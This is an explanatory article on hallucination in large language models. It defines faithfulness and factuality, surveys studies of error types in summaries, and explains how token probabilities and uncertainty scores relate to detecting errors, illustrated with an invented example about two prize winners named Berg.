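# Hallucination in large language models: factual errors, confusion between similar entities, and how faithfulness to a source is measured

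## What do hallucination, faithfulness and factuality mean?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request, and some of what it writes is false. The error is often small, such as a wrong name or date, and is stated as confidently as the true statements around it. Researchers and journalists call such a false statement a hallucination. Models have become much more reliable, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that even leading models still give false answers to simple factual questions when they work without a search engine or other tools.

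The word covers two kinds of failure that are easy to run together. A summary can depart from the document it summarises, and an answer can depart from the facts. An invented source of two sentences is enough to show the difference:

> Anna Berg, a chemist in Oslo, won the Holm Prize in 2019. Her colleague Anne Berg, a physicist in Bergen, won it in 2021.

### How a language model writes

A model produces text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything written so far. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* gives the standard formula, which multiplies the probabilities of the single steps into one probability for the whole output:

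P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the request, together with any source that comes with it, and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the output.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Anne Berg won the Holm Prize in", and each year is a single token. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to "2021", the correct year, 0.3 to "2019", and 0.1 to everything else combined. Software that always picks the most probable token will write 2021 every time. Chat systems commonly sample instead, drawing the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. If the probabilities are left unadjusted, sampling produces 2019 in about three runs out of ten, and the false sentence reads as smoothly as the correct one. The probabilities measure how well a token continues the text, so a false continuation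 can have a high probability.

The model learns the probabilities in training. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and learns grammar and many facts in the process. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them.

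A summary can be extractive or abstractive. An extractive system copies whole sentences from the source. This is fairly safe, but the second Berg sentence, copied alone, would contain a "her" and an "it" that refer to nothing. Language models normally use abstractive generation, which means composing new sentences, for example "A chemist and a physicist, both called Berg, have won the Holm Prize." This is shorter than the source and a better summary than either of its sentences. But the model has to match each name, year, profession and city to the right person again, and it can get any of them wrong.

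### Faithful or true

Faithfulness means that the source supports everything in the output. Factuality means that the output is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopted this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* because usage had been muddled. Some earlier work treated the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing.

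To pull them apart, suppose for a moment that the Berg source contains a misprint and that Anne Berg really won in 2022. Suppose also that Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø, a detail missing from the source. Four one-sentence summaries then fill all four combinations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Anna Berg, a chemist, won the Holm Prize in 2019. | Anne Berg won the Holm Prize in 2021. |
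| **Not faithful** | Anna Berg, who grew up in Tromsø, won the Holm Prize in 2019. | Anna Berg, a physicist in Bergen, won the Holm Prize in 2019. |

The summary with the misprint is faithful to its source but misinforms the reader. The Tromsø summary is correct, but nobody can confirm that from the source alone. The physicist in Bergen is an example of entity confusion, in which one person is given the attributes of a similar person.

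Unfaithful statements can be intrinsic or extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, as the physicist in Bergen does. An extrinsic error is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, such as the childhood in Tromsø. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a news text in which the US drug regulator approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the approval came in 2021 contains an intrinsic error. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic error, because the text doesn't mention any such trials.

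Both terms describe a statement's relation to the source, not whether it is true. Given the misprint, "Anne Berg won in 2022" is an intrinsic error even though it is correct. "Grew up in Tromsø" and "grew up in Hamar" are both extrinsic, though only the first is true. This is why people disagree about how much extrinsic material to tolerate. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, were willing to accept true background because it can improve a summary. Most of the literature that Ji and colleagues reviewed takes a more cautious view, since the source can't be used to check the addition. Tolerance is low in summarisation and higher in open-ended conversation, where a reply should engage the other person as well as stay faithful to the source.

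### From a source or from memory

If someone asks a chatbot who won the Holm Prize in 2019 without pasting in a document, the model has no source to draw on. It answers from what training left in its parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. People loosely call this its memory. Such an answer can be judged only for factuality, because there is no source for it to be faithful to. If the chatbot uses a search tool, the pages it retrieves become a source, so the answer can be judged for faithfulness too.

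Huang and colleagues divide hallucination into two classes. Factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world, while faithfulness hallucination conflicts with what the user supplied or with the rest of the output. The second class is broad enough to include failures to follow instructions, such as when a model is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and replies that the capital is Paris.

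Other researchers argue that hallucination should be defined separately from factuality, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this split in the field. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with material it had access to, either the input or the training data. They accordingly redefine "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it matches the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, it hallucinates if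 it answers Paris, even though Paris is true.

This distinction matters in practice because an outdated model needs newer information, while a model that invents things needs to stop answering when it lacks the information. The person who received the Tokyo answer is misinformed either way, though, and outsiders can rarely search a model's training data to tell which problem occurred. Bang and colleagues, for instance, build test questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it.

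Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fit all of these usages into one scheme. An evaluator must specify a reference world that determines what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources of information. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false in that reference world. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

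The scheme is useful when someone claims that a method cuts hallucinations by 40%, because it leads readers to ask which reference the evaluators used. However, it doesn't match every older definition. Under the scheme, claims can be true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. If the Berg source is the only reference, the claim about a childhood in Tromsø is unknown. Ji and colleagues would call it an extrinsic hallucination, while Liu and colleagues would not consider it a hallucination.

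### Abstention and calibration

A model can abstain, which means declining to answer. It might say "I don't know" or, if it was given a source, that the source does not contain the information. Abstaining would be the right response to a question about where Anna Berg studied. Bang and colleagues test for abstention by asking about things that do not exist. In one of their illustrations, a user asks about a non-existent Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and the model describes the store's collection.

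A model that abstains on every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. Yona and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to track both the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right scores 45% on the first measure and 90% on the second.

Whether a model should attempt a question depends on how likely its answer is to be right. The model's confidence is a good guide to this if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is correct. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct, just as it rains on about 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The model can write out its confidence, or researchers can compute it from the model's probabilities.

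Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still tell you nothing useful. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. It lacks what Yona and colleagues call discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with discrimination about as good as published studies report for real models. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

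### The word and the quarrel over it

In computer vision around 2000, "hallucination" was a positive term for filling in plausible pixels to sharpen a blurred image (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, *AI Hallucinations*, 2024). By 2018 it had come to mean an error. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that named objects absent from the picture. One system described a woman on the phone as sitting on a bench when the photograph contained no bench. On a standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from the systems of that time contained such an object. In the same year, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Researchers on summarisation then used it for content that the document does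 not support.

All of these tasks have an input, a picture or a text, to check the output against. Chatbots often have none, so the term came to mean getting facts about the world wrong. Facebook AI (2021), for example, complained that earlier chatbots hallucinate, meaning that they "confidently state information that isn't correct". ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought this sense into general use. In 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added it and made "hallucinate" its word of the year (University of Cambridge, 2023). Maleki and colleagues collected 333 publications that define the term and found no consistent definition among them.

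Many people dislike the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing a false memory with no intent to deceive, though they concede that fewer people know it. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), where it records some commenters' objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human characteristics to software. The same objection seems to apply to "confabulation". Maleki and colleagues note that "confabulation" also keeps the link to mental illness that critics of "hallucination" consider stigmatising, and they lean towards "fact fabrication".

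"Fabrication" describes an invented bookstore well, but it's a poor term for the Anna Berg the physicist error, where every word is in the source and only the arrangement is wrong. "Confabulation" has conflicting technical senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they can change with the random seed from run to run. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for errors that persist however the question is reworded.

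A more consequential dispute is whether only confident errors should count as hallucinations. Yona and colleagues think so, and they call a false answer with an honest hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration". Their reason is that if every error counts as a hallucination, a model in their simulation can eliminate hallucinations only by also withholding a large share of its correct answers, whereas a model that may hedge can keep those answers and flag the doubtful ones. This is still a minority definition, which Kim and colleagues found in 35% of the papers they audited. To prevent a model from reaching a perfect score by hedging every sentence, Yona and colleagues require each hedge to reflect the model's actual uncertainty about that answer. Their proposal is about answers from memory and applies less well to summaries. If the source in the request says that Anna Berg is a chemist,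 "Anna Berg may be a physicist" is a poor summary even though it is hedged.

From here on, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or its source does not support it. "Presents as fact" refers to the wording, not to the model's probability for the statement. If the year is wrong, a flat "2019" is a hallucination, but "Possibly 2019, but I am not sure" is only a mistake. The outdated answer about Tokyo counts as a hallucination. The childhood in Tromsø counts in a summary of the Berg source but would not count in an answer from memory. The summary that repeats a misprint also counts because it is false, even though it would pass a check against the source.

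## What kinds of factual error appear when a model rewrites a text?

A model that rewrites a text can swap two names, change the year of an event, use a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or add a detail that the source does not contain. The frequency of each error depends heavily on the model, the kind of text and the rules for counting. Most accounts start with a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, whose annotators checked one-sentence news summaries word by word. The systems they tested are long obsolete, but the study's figures are still cited, sometimes incorrectly.

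### One-sentence summaries of the news

The study used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. XSum treats each article's introductory sentence, written by the same journalist, as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. Systems train on these pairs to learn to write the summary from the document.

Maynez and colleagues collected five summaries of each of 500 articles, one from the journalist and one from each of four systems that had not trained on those articles. Two of the systems used older designs, a recurrent network that could copy words from the article and a convolutional network. The other two used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One of these was trained only on XSum, and the other, BERTS2S, started from BERT, a model that Google had already pretrained.

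Three annotators read every summary against its article and marked the words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true anyway. The last column below gives the share of summaries with an extrinsic error that all three annotators judged true.

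| Writer | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either | Extrinsic but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 3.5% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 7.0% |
| Transformer, XSum only | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 5.0% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, but later papers give other figures. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) reports "over 30%", which matches no hallucination rate in the original study. Another paper gives 64.1% for BERTS2S, which counts only extrinsic hallucinations.

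The study also uses its own definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic error adds material from outside it, even if the result contradicts the article. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A system that called Khan a "former London mayor" made an intrinsic error because it combined pieces of the article wrongly. A system that wrote about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" made an extrinsic error because the name "Nigel" does not occur in the article. By the same rule, "Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2021" would be intrinsic and "Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2020" extrinsic, although both contradict the source. Counting contradictions like the second one as extrinsic raises the share of extrinsic errors.

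The most surprising result in the table is that the journalists' sentences went beyond the article about as often as the systems' did, because an introduction often gives a first name, an office or a date that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The systems learned from these sentences to include such details, and added details of their own. The journalists' additions were presumably mostly true, though the researchers assumed this without checking. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic errors were false, and their full results range from 90% to 97%, depending on the system.

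However, that figure comes from a strict test. The annotators judged whole sentences, so a sentence with a correct date still failed if it contained one wrong name. One such sentence came from a fifth system, which the researchers dropped before the human evaluation. It correctly placed the mayoral election in 2016, a year the article doesn't mention, but it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and no MP has that name.

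### Sorting errors by what went wrong

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts errors by which part of a statement is wrong, which the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" do not identify. The error can be in the predicate (what happened), the participants (who or what took part) or the circumstances, such as time and place. Errors can also arise between statements. A pronoun can refer to the wrong person or to nobody, and a word such as "because" can join two facts in a way that the source does not. The remaining categories cover content from outside the source and sentences too ungrammatical to check.

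The researchers applied the scheme to 2,250 summaries of 500 news articles. Half of the articles came from XSum, with summaries by the same four systems that Maynez and colleagues had tested. The other half came from CNN and the Daily Mail, where summaries are about three sentences long. Three crowd workers labelled each sentence, and the researchers used the majority label.

The table illustrates each label using the Berg source. The percentages give the share of faulty summaries with each error, first for all systems and then for two pretrained ones, BART (on CNN and Daily Mail articles) and BERTS2S (on XSum). They can add up to more than 100% because one summary can contain several errors.

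| Error | Faulty summary of the Berg source | All | BART | BERTS2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Anna Berg declined the Holm Prize in 2019. | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Entity | Anna Berg, a physicist, won the Holm Prize in 2019. | 36% | 25% | 25% |
| Circumstance | Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2020. | 13% | 8% | 23% |
| Pronoun | Anna Berg is a chemist in Oslo. She won the Holm Prize in 2021. | 10% | 33% | 0% |
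| Link | Anne Berg won the Holm Prize because her colleague had won it before. | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Outside content | Anna Berg won the Holm Prize for her work on batteries. | 27% | 17% | 38% |
| Grammar | The Holm Prize Berg have chemist in 2019 Oslo won. | 12% | 17% | 3% |

Overall, 60% of the summaries contained at least one error, with rates of 43% for CNN and the Daily Mail and 92% for XSum. For BERTS2S, the rate was 84%, compared with 73% in the earlier study by Maynez and colleagues, probably because only two of the three annotators had to agree on an error, whereas the earlier study required all three.

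Pretraining reduced some kinds of error much more than others. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, 63% of the summaries from a 2018 system without pretraining were faulty, and 56% of those had an entity error, which is about 35% of all its summaries. For BART, entity errors appeared in 6% of all summaries. Pronoun errors fell only from about 11% to about 8% of all summaries, making them BART's most common error. These percentages come from small counts, but the direction makes sense. A system can get a name right from one sentence of the source, but it has to keep track of several to get "she" right. People miss pronoun errors too. When two annotators marked a pronoun error and the third disagreed, the third usually saw no error at all. Someone who has just read the article knows who "she" is and may not notice that the summary doesn't identify her.

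Some errors fit more than one category. An editor could correct "Anne Berg won the Holm Prize in 2019" by changing the name to Anna, which would make it an entity error, or by changing the year to 2021, which would make it a circumstance error. The annotators most often confused wrong predicates and wrong circumstances with content from outside the source. The percentages in a table of error types are therefore less precise than they look.

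### Additions that are unsupported but true

Content that a model adds from outside the source can be true, like Anna Berg's childhood in Tromsø, or invented. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, separated the true additions from the false ones. In their leading example, an article about asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The office and first name are not in the article, but both are correct, and they tell a reader who does not follow European politics who he is.

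In a study of 800 summaries that BART wrote of XSum articles, the source article supported 68% of the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in the summaries. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm online, and 1.9% misused something from the article. About half of the unsupported additions were true, compared with the 10% that Maynez and colleagues had found for their best system.

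The two results are closer than they look. BART was a stronger model than BERTS2S, and Cao and colleagues counted single items, while the earlier study judged whole sentences. If a summary contains two additions and each independently has a 50% chance of being true, both will be true only a quarter of the time.

True additions need a class of their own because checking against the source does not distinguish them from inventions. Cao and colleagues found that a simple comparison of words with the article identified unsupported items with 93% accuracy, but separated true items from false ones with only 81% accuracy. They raised the second figure to 91% by also using the probability a language model gave the item from the rest of the summary alone, and the probability from a model that could also read the article. The improvement suggests that a model's probabilities contain some information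 about truth that word matching misses.

The distinction between unsupported and false claims still changes results in 2026. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five leading models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Automatic checkers split each summary into small claims and calculated the share that were supported. When the checkers could consult only the source, human summaries of research papers for the general public scored 0.69, and every model scored between 0.72 and 0.75. When the checkers could also search the web, the human summaries recovered, because much of what the writers had added was correct background. On the other four collections, which included news and EU law, the human summaries led by about 0.06 even without the web.

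Some summaries allow more true additions than others. A popular science writer should explain what an enzyme is, but an assistant summarising a contract should not add a clause that such contracts usually contain, even if the parties did agree to such a clause.

### What recent models get wrong

Liu and colleagues also asked each of the five models to write an abstract for the draft of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* itself, which none of the models could have seen in training. The researchers instructed the models to preserve technical terms and numbers and to claim nothing beyond the text. All five abstracts read smoothly, but the researchers listed eight errors in them, at least one per abstract.

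Four of the eight errors replaced the right term or number with a similar one. Claude wrote "Cohen's kappa" for Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic for agreement between annotators, and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Gemini changed the name of a checking tool from FaStFact to "FactCheck". GPT-5.4 replaced one kind of bias with another. Two more errors were invented details. Qwen attached a range of scores to one particular tool, and Kimi singled out two models as the most alike, but the paper did neither. A reader would have to know the paper well to notice these errors.

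The last two errors on the list are reversed findings, and one of them is debatable. GPT-5.4 named Claude as the model closest to the human writers, but the paper names GPT. Gemini wrote that models grading their own summaries mainly inflate the scores for informativeness and faithfulness, which the researchers corrected to coherence and conciseness. But their results show that self-grading reduced the human writers' lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, on a five-point scale, and by only 0.08 on coherence and 0.07 on conciseness. Gemini's version fits those averages at least as well as the correction does. The list gives useful examples of errors but doesn't measure how common they are, since it covers only one source document and the researchers were marking summaries of their own work.

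Models also have trouble with details when the source is a whole book. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write short summaries answering questions about whole novels. An automatic checker measured how much of the relevant material each answer covered and whether its statements were faithful. The models did worse on single facts than on themes and supporting ideas, and their results depended on where the relevant passage appeared in the book.

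Errors matter more in summaries of clinical trials, because a plausible addition can affect treatment. In *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the records of 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Their instructions were to use only information from the record and to say when data were missing. One annotator then scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest by a wide margin on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55. A typical unsupported claim might explain how a drug works when the trial record doesn't include that information. The summaries averaged 2.29 on factual accuracy, which covered numerical results, and 2.73 on the handling of statistical claims.

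An average of 1.55 means that clear violations were common in this sample, despite an explicit ban. It does not measure how many of the added claims were false, since the annotator checked them against the record and not against medical knowledge. The evidence is also limited to one annotator and 51 summaries, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Williams cites a much larger clinical study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in only 1.47% of them, although they rated 44% of those as major. Part of the difference arises because this rate is per sentence and not per summary. If errors fall independently, a rate of 1.47% per sentence means that about 14% of ten-sentence summaries contain at least one.

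### Which errors are hard to recognise

*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily models recognise errors, rather than how often they make them, in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Starting from correct answers to questions and correct summaries of dialogues, GPT-4o inserted one error into each, and human annotators confirmed each error's type. An entity error replaces a name. A relation error keeps the names but changes what connects them, or changes an attribute such as a date. A sentence-level error adds a statement that corresponds to nothing in the original, for instance that Anna Berg gave her prize money to charity.

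Fourteen models then saw the original next to the altered version and had to name the type of error. The best results in English were these:

| Type of error | Answers to questions | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| Relation | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Sentence-level | 74.4% | 67.6% |

GPT-4o achieved all six figures, but they are less impressive than they sound because it had also written the errors. The order, however, was the same for every model, in both tasks and all four languages. Hindi was the hardest language, where GPT-4o's accuracy on sentence-level errors in summaries fell to 59.8%.

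The researchers chose the mix of errors, so these figures can't show which errors models make by themselves. They probably also understate the difficulty of real checking, where nobody supplies a corrected version for comparison. The task was to classify an error already known to be present, so a low score for sentence-level errors can mean that a model detected the added statement but gave it the wrong label. Still, the ranking is worrying given the clinical results, because models were worst at classifying wholesale additions, and unsupported additions were the main problem in the trial summaries. The automatic score that Williams used also had practically no correlation with the annotator's marks for unsupported claims.

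### What has become rarer

The 2020 figures can't be compared directly with those of 2026 because the studies differ in their source texts, their labels and what they count. A wrong year, for example, is a circumstance error in FRANK and a relation error in *Halluverse-M3*. Systems trained on XSum also learned to add details, while a current model is usually instructed not to. A fall from 73% would reflect all of these changes as well as better models.

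Some changes are clear even though the studies differ. Garbled sentences appeared in about a quarter of the faulty summaries from the oldest system in FRANK, but they have almost disappeared from the output of leading models. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human raters found the writing of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly more coherent than that of the human writers. Gross errors about the main subject of a short text, such as giving a candidate the wrong first name and party, also seem to have become much rarer. Entity errors were already much less common in the pretrained systems in FRANK, and the wrong names in the 2026 abstracts concern a statistic and a software tool rather than the paper's main finding.

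Wrong details, reversed comparisons and unsupported additions persist, and they seem to get worse as the source gets longer. Liu and colleagues sorted the research papers by length and found that the human lead in faithfulness, as graded by language models, was 0.26 points for the shortest third and 0.57 for the longest. The remaining errors are harder to notice than the old ones because readers have little reason to check the source when a summary is fluent and nearly always right.

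## How can a single wrong token make a passage false?

"Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2021" is false if the year is wrong, but it still shares seven of its eight words with the correct sentence, so a score that counts matching words hardly drops. A model could make most of the choices in writing this sentence differently without making it false, but only one year is correct.

### One sentence, token by token

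Suppose a model is summarising the Berg source and has written "Anna Berg". For the next word, it gives "won" a probability of 0.4, "received" 0.3, "was" 0.2 (on the way to "was awarded") and "took" 0.1. All four can lead to a true sentence, so it doesn't matter which one the software draws. The name of the prize is then easy to predict, because the model can copy it from the source.

After "in", only 2019 is right. Suppose, as in the earlier example with Anne Berg, that the right year has a probability of 0.6 and the other Berg's year, here 2021, has 0.3. If the remaining 0.1 goes to 2020, sampling produces a false sentence in four runs out of ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes errors less likely, because the software then squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which leaves 78% for 2019, 20% for 2021 and 2% for 2020. Always picking the most probable token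 would remove the error here, but if 2021 had been the most probable, this method would produce the wrong year every time.

Entropy is a common measure of how widely the probabilities spread. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible. In this example the entropy is 1.85 bits at the verb and 1.30 bits at the year, so the model is less certain at the verb, where a different choice is harmless, than at the year, where a wrong token would make the passage false. This makes errors hard to find from uncertainty alone.

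### How small risks add up

A longer passage has many positions, like the year, where one wrong token makes the passage false. If there are ten and the model gets each one right independently with probability 0.98, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general rule for tasks with many steps. With a chance p of getting each step right, the chance of getting t steps right is pᵗ, and it falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Applied to facts in a text, the rule gives these figures:

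| Chance that each position is right | At least one error in 10 | At least one error in 50 | Positions until an error is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | 64% | 35 |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 693 |

Raising accuracy from 98% to 99.9% makes the typical error-free stretch about twenty times longer, even though it looks like a small gain on a test of single questions.

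The rule assumes that every position carries the same risk and that errors are independent, but real errors may cluster. If they do, ten positions at 98% accuracy would still contain 0.2 errors on average. However, fewer than 18% of passages would contain any errors, and those passages would contain several.

The chance that a passage contains an error also depends on which tokens can make it false. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues against compounding the risk over every token, citing a measurement in which only 9% of tokens in ordinary text were "key". Models' success at tasks closely tracked how well they predicted those tokens and had little to do with how well they predicted the rest. In a 200-token passage, a 2% risk at every token would leave fewer than 2% of passages free of errors, while the same risk at only 18 key tokens would leave about 70% free of them. The 9% is not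 a count of names and dates, though, and a biography may well have a larger share of risky tokens.

### The first wrong token and the ones that complete it

Many names and numbers take more than one token. Suppose the software splits "Bergen" into "Ber" and "gen", and the model falsely writes "Anna Berg, a chemist in Bergen". After "in", the model gave "Oslo" and "Ber" similar probabilities. After "Ber", it gave "gen" a probability close to 1. Both tokens are part of the false name, but only "Ber" had a likely alternative, because "gen" just completes the spelling.

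Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, looked for this pattern in RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied sources. Annotators had marked the hallucinated stretches in each text. Snel and Oh used the output of three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral model, all from 2023, with 1,395 to 1,953 marked stretches per model. A typical stretch was six to eight tokens long. They recomputed the models' probabilities for each token and tested how well measures such as entropy separated hallucinated tokens from the rest.

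They report the results as AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. With entropy as the score, AUROC reached almost 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated stretch in all four models, but was barely above 0.5 for later tokens. Even for first tokens, the result varied widely between responses.

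The figure of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy detects errors in practice. The correct tokens in the comparison include many easy ones, such as "of" and the second halves of words, and telling a wrong name from a right one is harder. But the drop after the first token also appears in newer models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied Qwen3 models writing long answers from memory and found that entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim, then lost half of that rise within one token. The model's disagreement with a larger model that read the same text took three to five tokens to halve. The model's probabilities can therefore look normal again a few words into a false statement.

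### Which words in a biography are false?

A tool that highlights doubtful words must detect more than the start of an error. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called HalluEntity, built from 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. An earlier project had split the biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and labelled each one true or false. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to transfer those labels to the words of the original text, then checked the result. For instance, in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is correct but the place is false.

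The data contain 18,785 labelled units, about 120 per biography, and 15% of them are false. Yeh and colleagues call every unit an "entity", even words such as "he" and "on", so most of their entities are not names.

Errors concentrate in the words that carry information. Counted word by word, 36% of numbers, 34% of common nouns and 31% of proper nouns were part of a false unit, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. The rate for people's names was only 13%, probably because the request already contained the person's name. The share of false words also rose through the sentence, from 9% in the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. English sentences tend to open with something already known and put the new detail at the end, as in "She won the Holm Prize".

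The researchers then compared five ways of using token probabilities to flag errors. The table shows the results when Llama 3 8B read the biographies. The last two columns use the threshold that gave each method its best balance between false alarms and missed errors.

| Method | What it measures | AUROC | Flagged units that were false | False units that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How improbable the written token was | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
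| Entropy | How widely the probabilities spread | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | How much probability went to alternatives with a conflicting meaning | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | Likelihood, weighted by the token's importance to the sentence | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | Likelihood and entropy of keywords, plus uncertainty carried over from earlier tokens | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

CCP found every error, but only because it flagged everything. Focus did best, partly because it ignores words such as "is" and carries doubt forward from earlier words to later ones. If the phrase "Ukrainian club" is doubtful in a sentence about a footballer, Focus treats the club's name at the end of the sentence as somewhat doubtful too, even when the model gives the name a high probability. Plain likelihood raises more false alarms at the start of sentences and misses more errors at the end.

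Even Focus would be tiring to use. In an average biography, with 18 false units out of 120, it would find about 12 of the false units and wrongly flag about 19 correct ones. Many of these false alarms are names, which are hard for a model to predict even when they are correct.

ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but 17 other models computed the probabilities afterwards. The scores therefore measure how improbable the text was under another model, which limits what the test can show about a model's uncertainty in its own writing. The larger scoring models were rarely much better than the smaller ones.

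### Building on an earlier mistake

A wrong token stays in the text, and the model uses it to compute every later token. If the model has wrongly written that Anna Berg won in 2021, it may go on to say that Anne had won two years earlier, which fits the first error and adds a second.

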